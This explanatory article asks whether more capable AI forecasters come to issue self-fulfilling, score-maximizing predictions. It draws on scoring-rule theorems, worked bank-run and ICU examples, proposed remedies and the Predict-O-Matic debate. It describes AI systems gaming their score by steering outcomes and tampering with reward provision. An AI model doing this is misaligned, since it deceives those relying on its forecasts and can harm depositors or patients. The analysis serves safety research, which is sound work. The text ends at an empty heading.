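# Do more capable AI forecasters converge on predictions that manipulate outcomes?

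## What the question asks

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of how likely a certain bank is to suffer a run this month, and the system has a long record of accuracy. If the forecast is 10%, most depositors leave their money where it is and the bank survives the month. If it is 90%, they rush to withdraw their money, and even a solvent bank may fail within days. Either forecast can turn out to be right, so accuracy alone does not distinguish the one that ruins the bank from the one that leaves it standing. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) models this case with a formula in which exactly three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) match the probability of a run once readers have reacted to them.

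Predictions could change outcomes long before AI existed. *Self-fulfilling prophecy* quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's parable of a bank in Millingville, where a rumour of insolvency makes the bank insolvent. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where forecasting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit. With AI, very many people may consult the same forecaster at once, and its developers produced it using an automatic procedure for improving a score. The question is whether such forecasters, as they become more capable, move toward forecasts that score well because they influence events.

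### Scores, responses and fixed points

A forecaster here is any system that outputs probabilities for events, such as a language model that answers questions about the news, a hospital's risk classifier, or an "oracle AI" (a hypothetical powerful system allowed only to answer questions). The forecast is p, and the outcome is y, which equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

A scoring rule turns p and y into a number. The Brier loss is (p − y)², and lower is better: a forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. When the event has true probability q, the expected loss is

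q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can bring the term (p − q)² to zero by reporting p = q, but cannot change the rest. A scoring rule that makes honest reporting best in this way is called proper. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also proper. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, it is the negative of the loss that developers use to train large language models, so proper scoring rules are used in ordinary AI training as well as in forecasting contests.

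All of this assumes that announcing p doesn't change q. The leftover term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when q is 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible. If announcing p changes q, the leftover term can change too, which gives the forecaster a second way to lower its loss. The response function f gives the true probability of the event, f(p), once p is public. It is flat for the comet and rises with p for the bank.

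Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, treat the influence of predictions on outcomes as a general feature of predicting social life. This influence can make a forecast more or less likely to come true, and Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give an example of each. A lender whose model rates an applicant as risky charges a higher interest rate, which can cause the applicant to default. A hospital whose model flags a patient as likely to return after discharge arranges follow-up care, which can prevent the return. The direction of the effect is not always obvious in advance. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, asks which direction it would take for a recognized oracle with real influence on the stock market.

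A fixed point is a forecast that is accurate after its own effect is counted, f(p) = p. It is also called a self-fulfilling prediction, though a fixed point can exist even when a warning makes the predicted event less likely. At the hospital, for example, a 30% forecast might prompt just enough follow-up care that 30% of such patients return. If f is continuous, there is always at least one fixed point. The bank example has three, and the 60% forecast has the worst expected score of the three because it leaves the most uncertainty about what depositors will do.

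The score-maximizing forecast is the p with the best expected score, taking into account the forecast's effect on the outcome. Under the Brier loss it is the p that minimizes (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), where f(p) is the probability of the outcome when the forecast is p. It need not be a fixed point, so it can be inaccurate. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra attention to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is a fixed point, because any forecast above 70% makes the true risk 20% and any other forecast makes it 90%. The score-maximizing forecast is exactly 70%, which is 20 percentage points too low. Its expected Brier loss is 0.13, compared with 0.65 for a forecast of 90%, but it leaves every patient of this type without the extra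 care.

A forecaster can affect events without choosing its forecasts for their effects. For example, a broken system that printed "90%" every morning as the chance of a bank failing could start a bank run. The worry about manipulation is about forecasters that choose a forecast based on the results it would bring about, including results that make the event easier to predict. In an Alignment Forum post, Rubi and Johannes introduced the term "consequence-blind" for a forecaster that ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing it. Such a forecaster does not manipulate outcomes in this sense, though it may be highly influential and may even do harm.

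The worry comes from work on oracle AI. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pointed out that a system confined to answering questions still affects the world through its answers, and that a forecast that a stock will rise can prompt investors to bid it up. Perdomo and colleagues introduced a more rigorous framework and the term "performative prediction" in 2020, as Hudson recounts.

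### How a forecaster learns

Most current AI forecasters are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. In gradient training, developers give the network a batch of questions, compare its forecasts with the outcomes and compute the loss. The training program then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch. Nobody writes a rule for what the network should report. Its policy results from these many small steps, which is why people can disagree about what that policy is.

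The answer depends a good deal on where the training outcomes come from. In fixed-data training, the forecaster's predictions could not have affected the outcomes. If a network learns from the bank failures of the last century, the response function is flat on every example, because those banks had failed or survived before the network existed. In on-policy training, the outcomes occur after people have seen the forecaster's predictions and acted on them. The newspaper publishes today's figure, depositors react, and a month later the developers use the result as a training example.

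In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues distinguish updating a model's parameters from deploying the model. Only deployment changes the data that arrives later. Developers can make many updates between deployments, so a real system may fall between the two kinds of training. For instance, a new model may learn from events that its predecessor's published forecasts helped cause but its own forecasts did not affect.

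*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed dataset. Developers may add events that follow its release to a larger dataset for a later training run, but they may not use those events to choose among saved versions of the current model. Picking the version with the lowest error after deployment would favour versions that happened to push events toward their own forecasts, even if no gradient was ever computed through that influence.

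On-policy training does not automatically reward a forecaster for influencing outcomes, since the learning rule may hold the outcome probabilities fixed when it adjusts the forecast (a "stop-gradient").

### More capable in what sense

The most familiar measure of a forecaster's capability is its error on ordinary questions, meaning questions whose answers the forecast does not noticeably affect. By this measure, AI forecasters have improved very fast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is well within the noise. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but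 that nobody yet knows how far this success carries over to other kinds, such as forecasts conditional on another event. Questions whose answers depend on the published forecast also differ from the traditional kind.

Low error is a flawed measure of skill when people react to predictions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system repeatedly predicted whether participants would take one box or two in a choice task. When it always predicted two, its accuracy rose significantly because participants changed their behaviour. When it always predicted one, its accuracy stayed roughly level. Someone who looked only at the hit rate in the two-box condition would have thought the system was improving, although it never updated.

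Training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is an input that developers control, which makes it convenient for comparing models of different sizes. More compute usually lowers error, but its other effects depend on the data and the objective. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, more compute is supposed to bring the predictor closer to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the dataset and a set of prior assumptions by the rules of probability. That would improve its estimates, but would not by itself make it better at steering outcomes.

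Greater generality is the sense of "more capable" that matters most for manipulation. It concerns the range of things a model can represent, particularly whether they include the model itself and its audience. A forecaster could be superb at reading balance sheets but have no representation of the fact that depositors read its output. It could not then work out the score-maximizing forecast, because that requires an estimate of f. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster has full information about f, which is reasonable for their purpose but presupposes a good deal of capability. The post *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, which its author labelled brainstorming, warns that a system that learned to fill in the hidden parts of a data file may start to give manipulative answers if it is placed in an interactive setting and builds those interactions into its model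 of the world.

A forecaster's influence is distinct from its capability, though it will probably grow with it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) predicts that the effect of AI forecasts on society will grow proportionally as the systems approach the level of the best human forecasters. A forecaster that people trust more faces a steeper response function, meaning that its forecasts change outcomes more, even if it chooses them in the same way as before. A growing effect on events is therefore not in itself evidence of a growing tendency to manipulate.

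### What "converge" could mean

In mathematics, convergence usually refers to the limit of one training run, meaning where the forecasts settle if training continues with the model, the source of data and the learning rule held fixed. The forecasts may not settle on the one that maximizes the score. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, observe that the stable points of repeated retraining can be far from optimal when the loss includes the model's own effect on the data. A run that settles at such a point has converged, but it doesn't support the claim that forecasters end up manipulating outcomes.

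"Converge" can also describe a trend across models. Researchers would train a series of forecasters, each with more compute than the last, and measure how far each finished model's forecasts are from the score-maximizing ones. The distance might shrink along the series even if no single run reached zero, or it might shrink for a while and then stop.

Or the claim may be about behaviour in situations unlike training. After fixed-data training, the bank question is such a situation, because the forecaster has seen thousands of questions about banks but none in which its answer affected the outcome. Rubi and Johannes point out that if the training set contains no such case, it is unclear how the forecaster will generalize to one.

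Evidence for one of these readings need not bear on the others. A theorem that on-policy training ends at a fixed point is little evidence about a language model that was trained on old news and whose forecasts first reach an audience after release. Similarly, if ever larger models forecast historical questions more and more accurately, that does not establish a trend toward honesty. On those questions f is flat, so the honest forecast and the score-maximizing forecast are the same number, and the results would be just as good if every model were disposed to exploit the depositors. The different senses of "more capable" add further possibilities. For example, a trend with compute might appear only once models are general enough to represent their readers, and experiments on small models would then miss it.

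### Two positions

One position is that a forecaster that predicts the world well enough will also predict its own effect on the world, and will come to choose the forecast that scores best with that effect included. Hudson names several ways this could happen even if no gradient passes through the forecast's effect. For example, a model could learn to search for high-scoring forecasts, or competition could select among models.

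The opposing view is that training determines how a forecaster uses added capability. If it never gained anything in training by influencing events, it will use that capability to estimate probabilities better. Bengio and colleagues defend a version of this view for their own design. They argue that more computation brings the predictor closer to the honest answer, and that forecasters that would cause serious harm through coordinated errors are rare at every level of training loss.

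## What a forecaster that maximizes its score would report

If a forecaster chooses the forecast that maximizes its score, the scoring rule and the response function determine its reports, whatever kind of training produced it. These reports are usually not fixed points.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate

Let G(p) be the expected score for announcing p when the event's true probability is also p. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores G is lowest at 50% and highest at 0% and 100%, because confident forecasts that prove right earn the most. Under every strictly proper rule (one where honesty is the only best report) G is a convex curve. If the curve is smooth, the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q is

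S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

This expected score is the height, at q, of the tangent to the curve at p. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so if q doesn't depend on the forecast, no forecast has a higher expected score than q.

If the forecast does affect the event, q becomes f(p). Oesterheld and colleagues differentiate the expected score, and for two outcomes its slope is

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p).

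The term containing f(p) − p rewards accuracy and is zero at a fixed point. The remaining term, G′(p)f′(p), is the gain from shifting the event's probability toward one that is easier to score well on. Unless this term is also zero at the fixed point, some slightly inaccurate forecast nearby scores better than the fixed point.

For example, if an event's only fixed point is 70% and its probability rises by two percentage points for every ten-point rise in the forecast, the score-maximizing forecast under the Brier loss is about 77%. Publishing that forecast makes the true probability about 71%. The forecaster accepts some inaccuracy because the higher forecast makes the event slightly more predictable.

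Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem entirely. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function whose only fixed point is that probability, but under which another forecast scores higher. They start with f(p) = p, which makes every forecast a fixed point. Because G is strictly convex, some more extreme forecast then scores higher than the chosen point. They then tilt f very slightly toward the chosen point, which makes it the only fixed point but barely changes the scores, so the more extreme forecast still scores higher. The tilted f has a slope below 1, so the incentive exists even when the world dampens the forecaster's influence.

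These cases are not rare. A second theorem covers smooth response functions drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't concentrate on special cases. With probability 1, no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and score-maximizing. A forecast could be both only if f or G were exactly flat at that point, and a random smooth curve almost never is. The theorem doesn't cover forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. It also doesn't show how large the gap is, and the gap may be negligible when the audience hardly reacts.

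### The bank run, scored

The bank-run example shows how far apart accuracy and score can be. Its response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Oesterheld and colleagues give this function, and the scores can be calculated from it. Their quadratic score equals 1 minus twice the Brier loss, so it ranks forecasts in the same order as the Brier loss, except that higher numbers are better.

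| Announced chance of a run | True chance once announced | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected score, so a forecaster that had to choose a fixed point would have no reason to prefer 90% to 10%. A forecaster free to report any number can score higher than both. The slope of the expected score is −0.64 at 10% and 1.024 at 90%, so a more extreme forecast improves the score in either direction. Below 10%, the score peaks at 0.844 with a forecast of about 3%. Above 90%, it keeps rising up to 100%, which is the best forecast of all. The score maximizer therefore reports that a run is certain, even though the bank still has a 5.4% chance of surviving. Compared with an honest forecast of 10%, this report gains the forecaster 0.072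 points and raises the probability of a run from 10% to 94.6%.

Under the logarithmic score, the maximizer instead forecasts about a 97% chance that the bank fails, because a forecast of 100% would risk an infinite penalty if the bank survived. The 97% forecast makes the true probability of failure about 94%, so the depositors still face a likely bank failure.

The 60% forecast is perfectly accurate once announced, yet only forecasts between about 43% and 60% score worse. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves more generally that a learning algorithm can always efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes even after the forecasts influence them, including when the response function jumps. The guarantee covers a chosen set of statistical tests and allows the predictor to randomize. Perdomo then constructs a case where a predictor passes every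 such test and is calibrated (events to which it gives 50% happen half the time), but still has the highest possible expected loss and explains none of the variation in outcomes.

Self-fulfilling forecasts and score-maximizing forecasts are different targets, so evidence that a forecaster approaches one is not evidence that it approaches the other. If a forecaster in the bank example settled at 90%, the bank would probably fail and the forecast would look like manipulation, but a maximizer with full knowledge would have said 100%. A maximizer can be recognized by forecasts that are wrong in the direction that raises its score.

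### How large the errors can be

The slope formula also gives the size of the error. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there must be zero, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The error is thus the audience's sensitivity at that forecast multiplied by a number that depends only on the scoring rule. For the quadratic score that number is p − ½, so the error cannot exceed half the steepest slope of f. If a ten-point change in the forecast changes the event's probability by at most two points, the forecast can be off by at most ten points. For the logarithmic score the limit is a little under half as large, about 4.5 points in the same case.

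Oesterheld and colleagues checked these limits by simulation. With two outcomes and a straight-line response function, the worst error equaled the limit for slopes up to 0.5. As the slope rose above 0.5, the worst error shrank because f approached f(p) = p, where every forecast is accurate.

They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes under the quadratic score. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions and computed the score-maximizing forecast and the fixed point for each, abandoning 52 runs that took longer than two minutes and leaving 948. The mean inaccuracy, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced probabilities and the true ones, was 0.100. Wrongly shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another would produce about the same error. The mean distance from the fixed point was larger, at 0.152. The medians were lower, at 0.076 and 0.092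 respectively, because a minority of runs with large values raised the means.

Errors in these runs tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence, but only loosely (a correlation of 0.31). They were more strongly correlated with how far the fixed point lay from an even split across the five outcomes (0.41). These results are not estimates for real forecasters. The simulated worlds reacted strongly to the forecast because of how the researchers drew the functions, and most real events depend less heavily on anybody's forecast. The simulations do show that the errors aren't confined to contrived cases.

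### Changing the scoring rule

If greater capability does drive forecasters to the score-maximizing forecast, the natural remedy is to change the score so that its maximum lies at a better forecast. For two outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit L on the slope of f can choose a rule that brings the maximum arbitrarily close to a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules, in which G′(p) grows like e^(Kp). The ratio G′/G″ is then 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K, which shrinks as K grows.

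The drawback of the exponential rule is that it penalizes a small misreport exponentially more at high probabilities than at low ones. An expert might have millions of dollars at stake on a forecast near two-thirds and only a few cents on one near one-half. An AI system trained on such a score might learn to forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this problem, with stakes that vary exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

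Near-perfect honesty also doesn't determine which fixed point the forecaster picks. An exponential rule that rises with p favours the highest one, which is 90% in the bank example. The forecaster would report the probability of a run almost exactly, but it would have chosen to cause that run. A mirror-image rule would favour 10%, but the designer would have to know beforehand which outcome is bad.

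With three or more outcomes, the guarantee of near-honesty disappears. The proof works because a forecast over three outcomes can move in more than one direction. Oesterheld and colleagues find a path of forecasts along which the honest score stays constant, then construct a world where moving along the path shifts the outcome in a different direction that raises the score. Such worlds exist for every proper scoring rule. The proof forces only a small error, about 0.013 times L when L is small, so the theorem limits what a designer can promise but doesn't predict large errors in practice.

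Another way to discourage misreporting is to penalize it. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds an audit whose expected penalty grows with the distance between the forecast and the event's probability before the forecast. He studies two kinds of audience. In one, the probability moves toward the forecast, as with inflation, and the score-maximizing forecast is too extreme. In the other, an extreme forecast pushes the probability back toward 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory seems certain. The score-maximizing forecast is then too moderate, so a manipulative forecaster needn't always sound overconfident.

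Chan proves that no audit penalty makes exact honesty optimal under a strictly proper rule, except in special cases such as an event at 50%. The expected penalty is lowest at the honest forecast and nearly flat around it, so a small enough exaggeration improves the score by more than it adds to the penalty. A larger penalty does shrink the distortion. In the earlier example with a fixed point of 70%, Chan's formula gives a forecast of 72.5% if the audit weighs as much as the Brier loss, and 70.4% if it weighs ten times as much.

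Chan's full solution is to give the forecaster a constant score, like a salary, so that the audit is the only thing left for it to optimize. He doubts that this carries over to algorithms, since it isn't clear how an audit would penalize them. The audit also requires someone who can tell what the honest probability was, and anyone who could do that reliably would have less need for the forecaster.

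*Conditional forecasts.* Many forecasts affect events only through a decision that someone makes after reading them. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a Covid-19 forecast that leads policy makers to impose social distancing. In their simplified version a prediction of many cases prevents them and a prediction of few cases allows them, so no single forecast can be right. A pair of forecasts can be: many cases without distancing, few with it. Once the forecast specifies the decision, it has no further effect on the answer. (This is less help with the bank, where the readers' reaction is the very event in question.)

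A forecaster can improve its score by lying in conditional forecasts, because nobody can score the forecast for the option not taken. To put an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm in medical terms, suppose a patient has a 50% chance of recovery with one treatment and a 25% chance with another. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor picks the better treatment and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better treatment works only 20% of the time, the doctor picks the worse one. The outcome is then easier to predict, so the expected loss falls to about 0.19, and the lie is never exposed because no one receives the better treatment.

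Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules fail in general when a forecast can affect the outcome, and they propose two remedies. The first is to reward the forecaster with the decision maker's own utility, which removes the incentive to mislead but requires someone to be able to state that utility. The second is to estimate how unpredictable the event turned out to be and subtract that from the loss. Only the (p − q)² term remains, so the forecaster gains nothing by making events more predictable. The estimate needs at least two outcomes for each condition that arises under the same forecast. A hospital with many similar patients could collect these, but a newspaper forecasting the fate of one bank would see only one outcome.

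*Joint scoring.* Hudson keeps the conditional forecasts but has two or more forecasters compete. Each one's score is its own proper score minus the average of its rivals' proper scores. If a forecaster steers the decision toward a more predictable option, everyone's proper score rises by the same amount, so the advantage cancels. The decision maker also judges each option by the most favourable forecast anyone gives it. In the treatment example, suppose one forecaster claims 20% for the better treatment and its rival honestly reports 50%. The doctor believes the rival and chooses that treatment. The liar's expected Brier loss is 0.34 and the rival's is 0.25, so lying lowers the liar's joint score by 0.09 points.

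Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best option and all forecasters report honestly about that option. Under a symmetry condition, meaning the rule doesn't need to specify which outcomes are good, only zero-sum scores can achieve this. Hudson concludes that such incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident and that developers would have to build them in.

A toy experiment supports the idea. Hudson trained small networks to forecast eight outcomes under each of eight possible actions, using gradients that deliberately included the forecast's effect on the decision. Without the zero-sum score, the networks became more accurate about whichever action the decision maker took but less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's utility levelled off early. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy and utility kept improving. The theorem's main weakness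 is its assumption that all the forecasters have access to the same true probabilities. If one has much more information than the others, their scores no longer offset its own, and it can again raise its score by steering the decision toward questions that only it can answer well. Hudson's experiments with forecasters that disagreed somewhat did not show this problem, but the networks and the decisions were very simple.

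### What the theory takes for granted

All of these results assume a forecaster that chooses its forecasts to maximize its expected score. The theorems identify the forecast with the highest expected score, but they don't show that gradient training or any other process produces a system that looks for it.

In the model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the forecaster also knows f, while the person asking for the forecast does not. To see that 100% is the best answer in the bank example, the forecaster must know how depositors would react to a forecast of 100%, which they may never have heard before. If it knew only how they respond to forecasts near 10%, it would find the small improvement at 3% and have no reason to suspect a larger one at 100%. A score maximizer that wrongly believed its readers would ignore its forecast would report its honest estimate.

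## The argument that capability closes the gap

To report the score-maximizing forecast, a forecaster must be able to find it and be disposed to announce it. The argument for convergence is that ordinary improvement in forecasting will eventually produce both the ability and the disposition, even if no developer intends it. The argument has five premises, which different people have defended, several while discussing an imaginary forecasting machine called Predict-O-Matic. Abram Demski introduced the machine in a 2019 story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, and imagined it being trained roughly by gradient descent.

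### 1. Scoring by outcomes rewards influence

Proper scoring guarantees honesty only if forecasts don't affect events. Boeken and colleagues note that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. If forecasts do affect events, a forecaster can also gain by making the event more predictable. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that this is true even of a "myopic" forecaster, one that chooses each forecast only for that forecast's accuracy, not to make later questions easier. Its best forecast is one that makes the announced outcome almost inevitable.

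Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model whose forecast of a falling stock price leads its users to sell. They doubt that readers refusing to bring about bad outcomes would offer much protection. This would favour forecasts of futures that look good to readers, and people are poor judges of complicated futures. Even a forecast of an obviously bad outcome can be self-fulfilling, since any one investor who expects the price to fall is better off selling.

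However, a reward for influence has no effect on a model's forecasts if developers never use the scores of published forecasts to adjust the model and the model itself doesn't optimize for a high score.

### 2. More optimization brings a learner closer to the best score

The forum user John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied to Demski that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling forecasts by default. Lukas Finnveden disagreed in the comments. He argued that if the machine trains on the outcomes that follow its published forecasts, a version that happens to find self-fulfilling forecasts will make fewer errors, so training will favour it. With enough search and exploration, training should end with a machine that finds fixed points. His clearest example is an algorithm that changes itself at random after every error, with bigger changes after bigger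 errors. It stops changing only once its forecasts come true, for whatever reason.

Michael Cohen, a researcher in reinforcement learning (training a system to choose actions that earn a reward), makes a more general claim in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He expects future training algorithms to discard low-reward policies much faster than evolution has. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet most people don't aim at that. Cohen's explanation is that evolution is slow and can test a change only in the real world. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy in imagined situations, including rare ones, and correct it where it scores badly.

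More optimization may not close the gap, because it only improves what the learning rule targets, and that may not include the effect of the learner's forecasts. An early forum version of the convergence argument failed for this reason, as its author later acknowledged. Suppose a model predicts a quarrel between two colleagues 70% of the time and a reconciliation 30% of the time, and whichever it predicts happens. Its forecasts already match the data, so training doesn't change the proportions, even if reconciliations are easier to predict in detail.

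### 3. Better world models include the forecaster and its readers

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a capable language model must represent much of the world around an author as well as the author, because what people write depends on their circumstances. That world now includes people who consult predictive models. A model would predict next year's news better if it represented what forecasters will announce and how readers will react, and it may be one of those forecasters itself.

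A more capable forecaster might recognize itself in its model of the world. In the comments on John_Maxwell's post, Evan Hubinger argued that once a model has to describe itself to fit its training data, it holds the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its world model. A simpler model would use one copy for both. Because training tends to favour simple models, Hubinger expects it to produce one that identifies the forecaster in its world model with its own decisions.

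Self-recognition may not be necessary. In a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell imagines a machine whose only information about a certain forecaster is that its announcements always come true. The forecaster could be a different machine. The first machine drafts a story in which the forecaster announces X, then works out that announcing X would lead to X′ instead. This contradicts the forecaster's perfect record, so the machine changes the announcement to X′ and repeats the process until announcement and outcome agree. The result is a fixed point, which is usually not the forecast that scores best.

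John_Maxwell originally objected that a machine may learn about itself only in the way it learns about anything else, much as a neuroscientist has to study brains despite having one. It could have a lot of information about a system called Predict-O-Matic without treating that system as the one producing the current answer. It also can't look up its own forecast while it is still computing it.

### 4. As ordinary error shrinks, influence is the main gain left

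The formula for the expected Brier loss, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), makes this premise exact. Suppose an event's probability q is 60% and the forecast p is 70%. The forecasting error adds 0.01 to the expected loss, and the uncertainty of the outcome adds 0.24. Better estimation can remove the 0.01, but only a change in q can reduce the 0.24. If q rose to 90%, an accurate forecast would have an expected loss of 0.09.

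An accurate forecaster can exaggerate slightly with very little penalty, because the formula squares the error. Suppose the event's probability moves a fifth of the way from 60% toward whatever the forecaster announces. Announcing 61% instead of 60% then adds about 0.00006 to the loss because the forecast is less accurate, and removes about 0.0004 because the outcome is less uncertain.

How much a forecaster can gain in total depends on how strongly its audience reacts. Chan derives the best forecast for an event whose probability moves a fixed share α of the way toward the forecast. Without an audit, and for α below one-half, it is

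q + α(2q − 1)/(2 − 4α),

or 100% if the formula gives a higher number, where q is the probability before the announcement. For an event that starts at 60%, the results are as follows.

| Share of the way the probability moves (α) | Best-scoring forecast | True probability once announced | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 20% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.239 |
| 40% | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
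| 50% | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

When the share is 20%, the best forecast scores only 0.0007 better than the honest one. A forecaster would gain as much by removing an error of 2.6 percentage points on a question where nobody reacts to the forecast. When the share is 50%, the improvement is 0.04, which is equivalent to removing an error of 20 points. So if readers react strongly, even a mediocre forecaster can gain more from influencing the outcome than from estimating it better. If they react weakly, this happens only when the forecaster's remaining errors are very small.

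The premise also assumes that the forecaster has nothing left to learn. If half of the events it puts at 60% really have a 90% chance and the other half a 30% chance, learning to tell them apart would cut its average loss from 0.24 to 0.15 without influencing anything. It is unclear how much today's forecasters can still improve in this way.

### 5. A general reasoner can work out the strategy for itself

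In a forum exchange, someone proposed fixed-data training as a safeguard. A commenter replied that a superintelligent model could deduce from first principles that self-fulfilling prophecies exist, even if it had never encountered one in training.

Anyone who understands that people act on the newspaper's bank forecast, and that the forecaster is scored on what happens next, can see that an extreme figure might score well. A model trained on human writing may not have to work this out for itself, because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, such data probably include people thinking through the effects of predictions, including their own. The data contain no case in which the model gained from its own influence or lost by trying to use it.

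An example from John_Maxwell helps explain why a model might still not use the strategy. A prominent stock analyst is about to write that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month, but realizes that the column will make investors sell. The analyst drops it and looks for a column that will remain true after publication. A system that simply turns input data into a prediction doesn't perform this extra search.

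### Ability and disposition

A model can identify the forecast that would score best without being disposed to make it. Suppose the newspaper asks its model which announcement about the bank would get the best score, and the model correctly answers 100%. The newspaper then asks for the chance of a bank run, and the model answers 10%, which is accurate once published. The two answers are consistent, and both draw on the same knowledge of how depositors behave.

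If the premises about world models and general reasoning are true, a capable model could find the score-maximizing forecast. The premises about outcome scoring and shrinking error describe how much a forecaster would gain by influencing outcomes if it tried to. They would be just as true if every forecaster ignored that incentive. Only the premise about optimization explains how a forecaster becomes disposed to manipulate, and it applies only if influencing outcomes improved the score during training. The argument therefore depends on that premise far more than on any of the others.

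Self-fulfilling forecasts are weak evidence of such a disposition, because a learner can arrive at them without preferring them. Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple model of this in a comment on John_Maxwell's post. A machine announces one of two outcomes, A or B. Announcing A makes A happen 99% of the time, and announcing B makes B certain. The machine estimates how often B happens, without accounting for any effect of its announcements, and announces B that often. If it announces B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so its estimate gradually rises until it announces B every time.

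In Kosoy's model this drift happens to end at the best possible score, but with different numbers it can end below it. If announcing A makes A happen 90% of the time and announcing B makes B happen 80% of the time, the machine settles at announcing B in one round out of three. It is then right about 87% of the time, although always announcing A would make it right 90% of the time.

Demski thinks the line between drifting and searching is blurry. If a man often asks Predict-O-Matic what he will do, and tends to do what it says, his behaviour becomes more regular. The machine learns the pattern, and its forecasts come to work as suggestions. The man and the machine together find a fixed point, though no part of the machine searches for one. If the machine later learns to anticipate this process, it may forecast the end result directly, and some of the search then takes place inside the machine.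 A disposition to make self-fulfilling forecasts might develop this way, but it still would not be a disposition to choose the self-fulfilling forecast with the best score.

The most developed argument that advanced systems will pursue their score concerns reinforcement learning agents. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealized agent that must infer its goal from its observations. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary for general readers in The Conversation, illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays a number for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Past rewards fit equally well with the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera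 sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward follows the paper, so the agent then tries to control what the camera sees.

A forecaster's past scores are similarly ambiguous. They are consistent with two hypotheses, that good scores come from knowing what will happen and that they come from outcomes matching the announced forecast for whatever reason. These hypotheses have different implications only when announcing a forecast can change the outcome.

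But Cohen and colleagues begin with an agent that already chooses its actions to maximize reward. Their argument shows what such an agent would come to count as reward, but not whether training produces a forecaster that plans to raise its score. It also depends on further assumptions that Cohen sets out in the *Hear This Idea* interview, including that the agent can experiment without giving up much reward and that it doesn't start out strongly biased toward the intended hypothesis. Cohen thinks the second assumption would fail for a chess-playing agent, because "I am rewarded for winning" is a much simpler theory than one involving a computer on planet Earth that someone could tamper with. It may also fail for a forecaster that knows only balance sheets.

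Cohen is also less worried about systems that don't plan far ahead. He says supervised learning, in which a model learns to match correct answers, could be called an extremely short-sighted form of reinforcement learning. Short-sightedness would remove most of the motive to seize control of the scoring process, but not the incentive that Hubinger and colleagues describe, since choosing the best-scoring answer to the current question requires no long-term plan.

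### What the argument predicts as models scale

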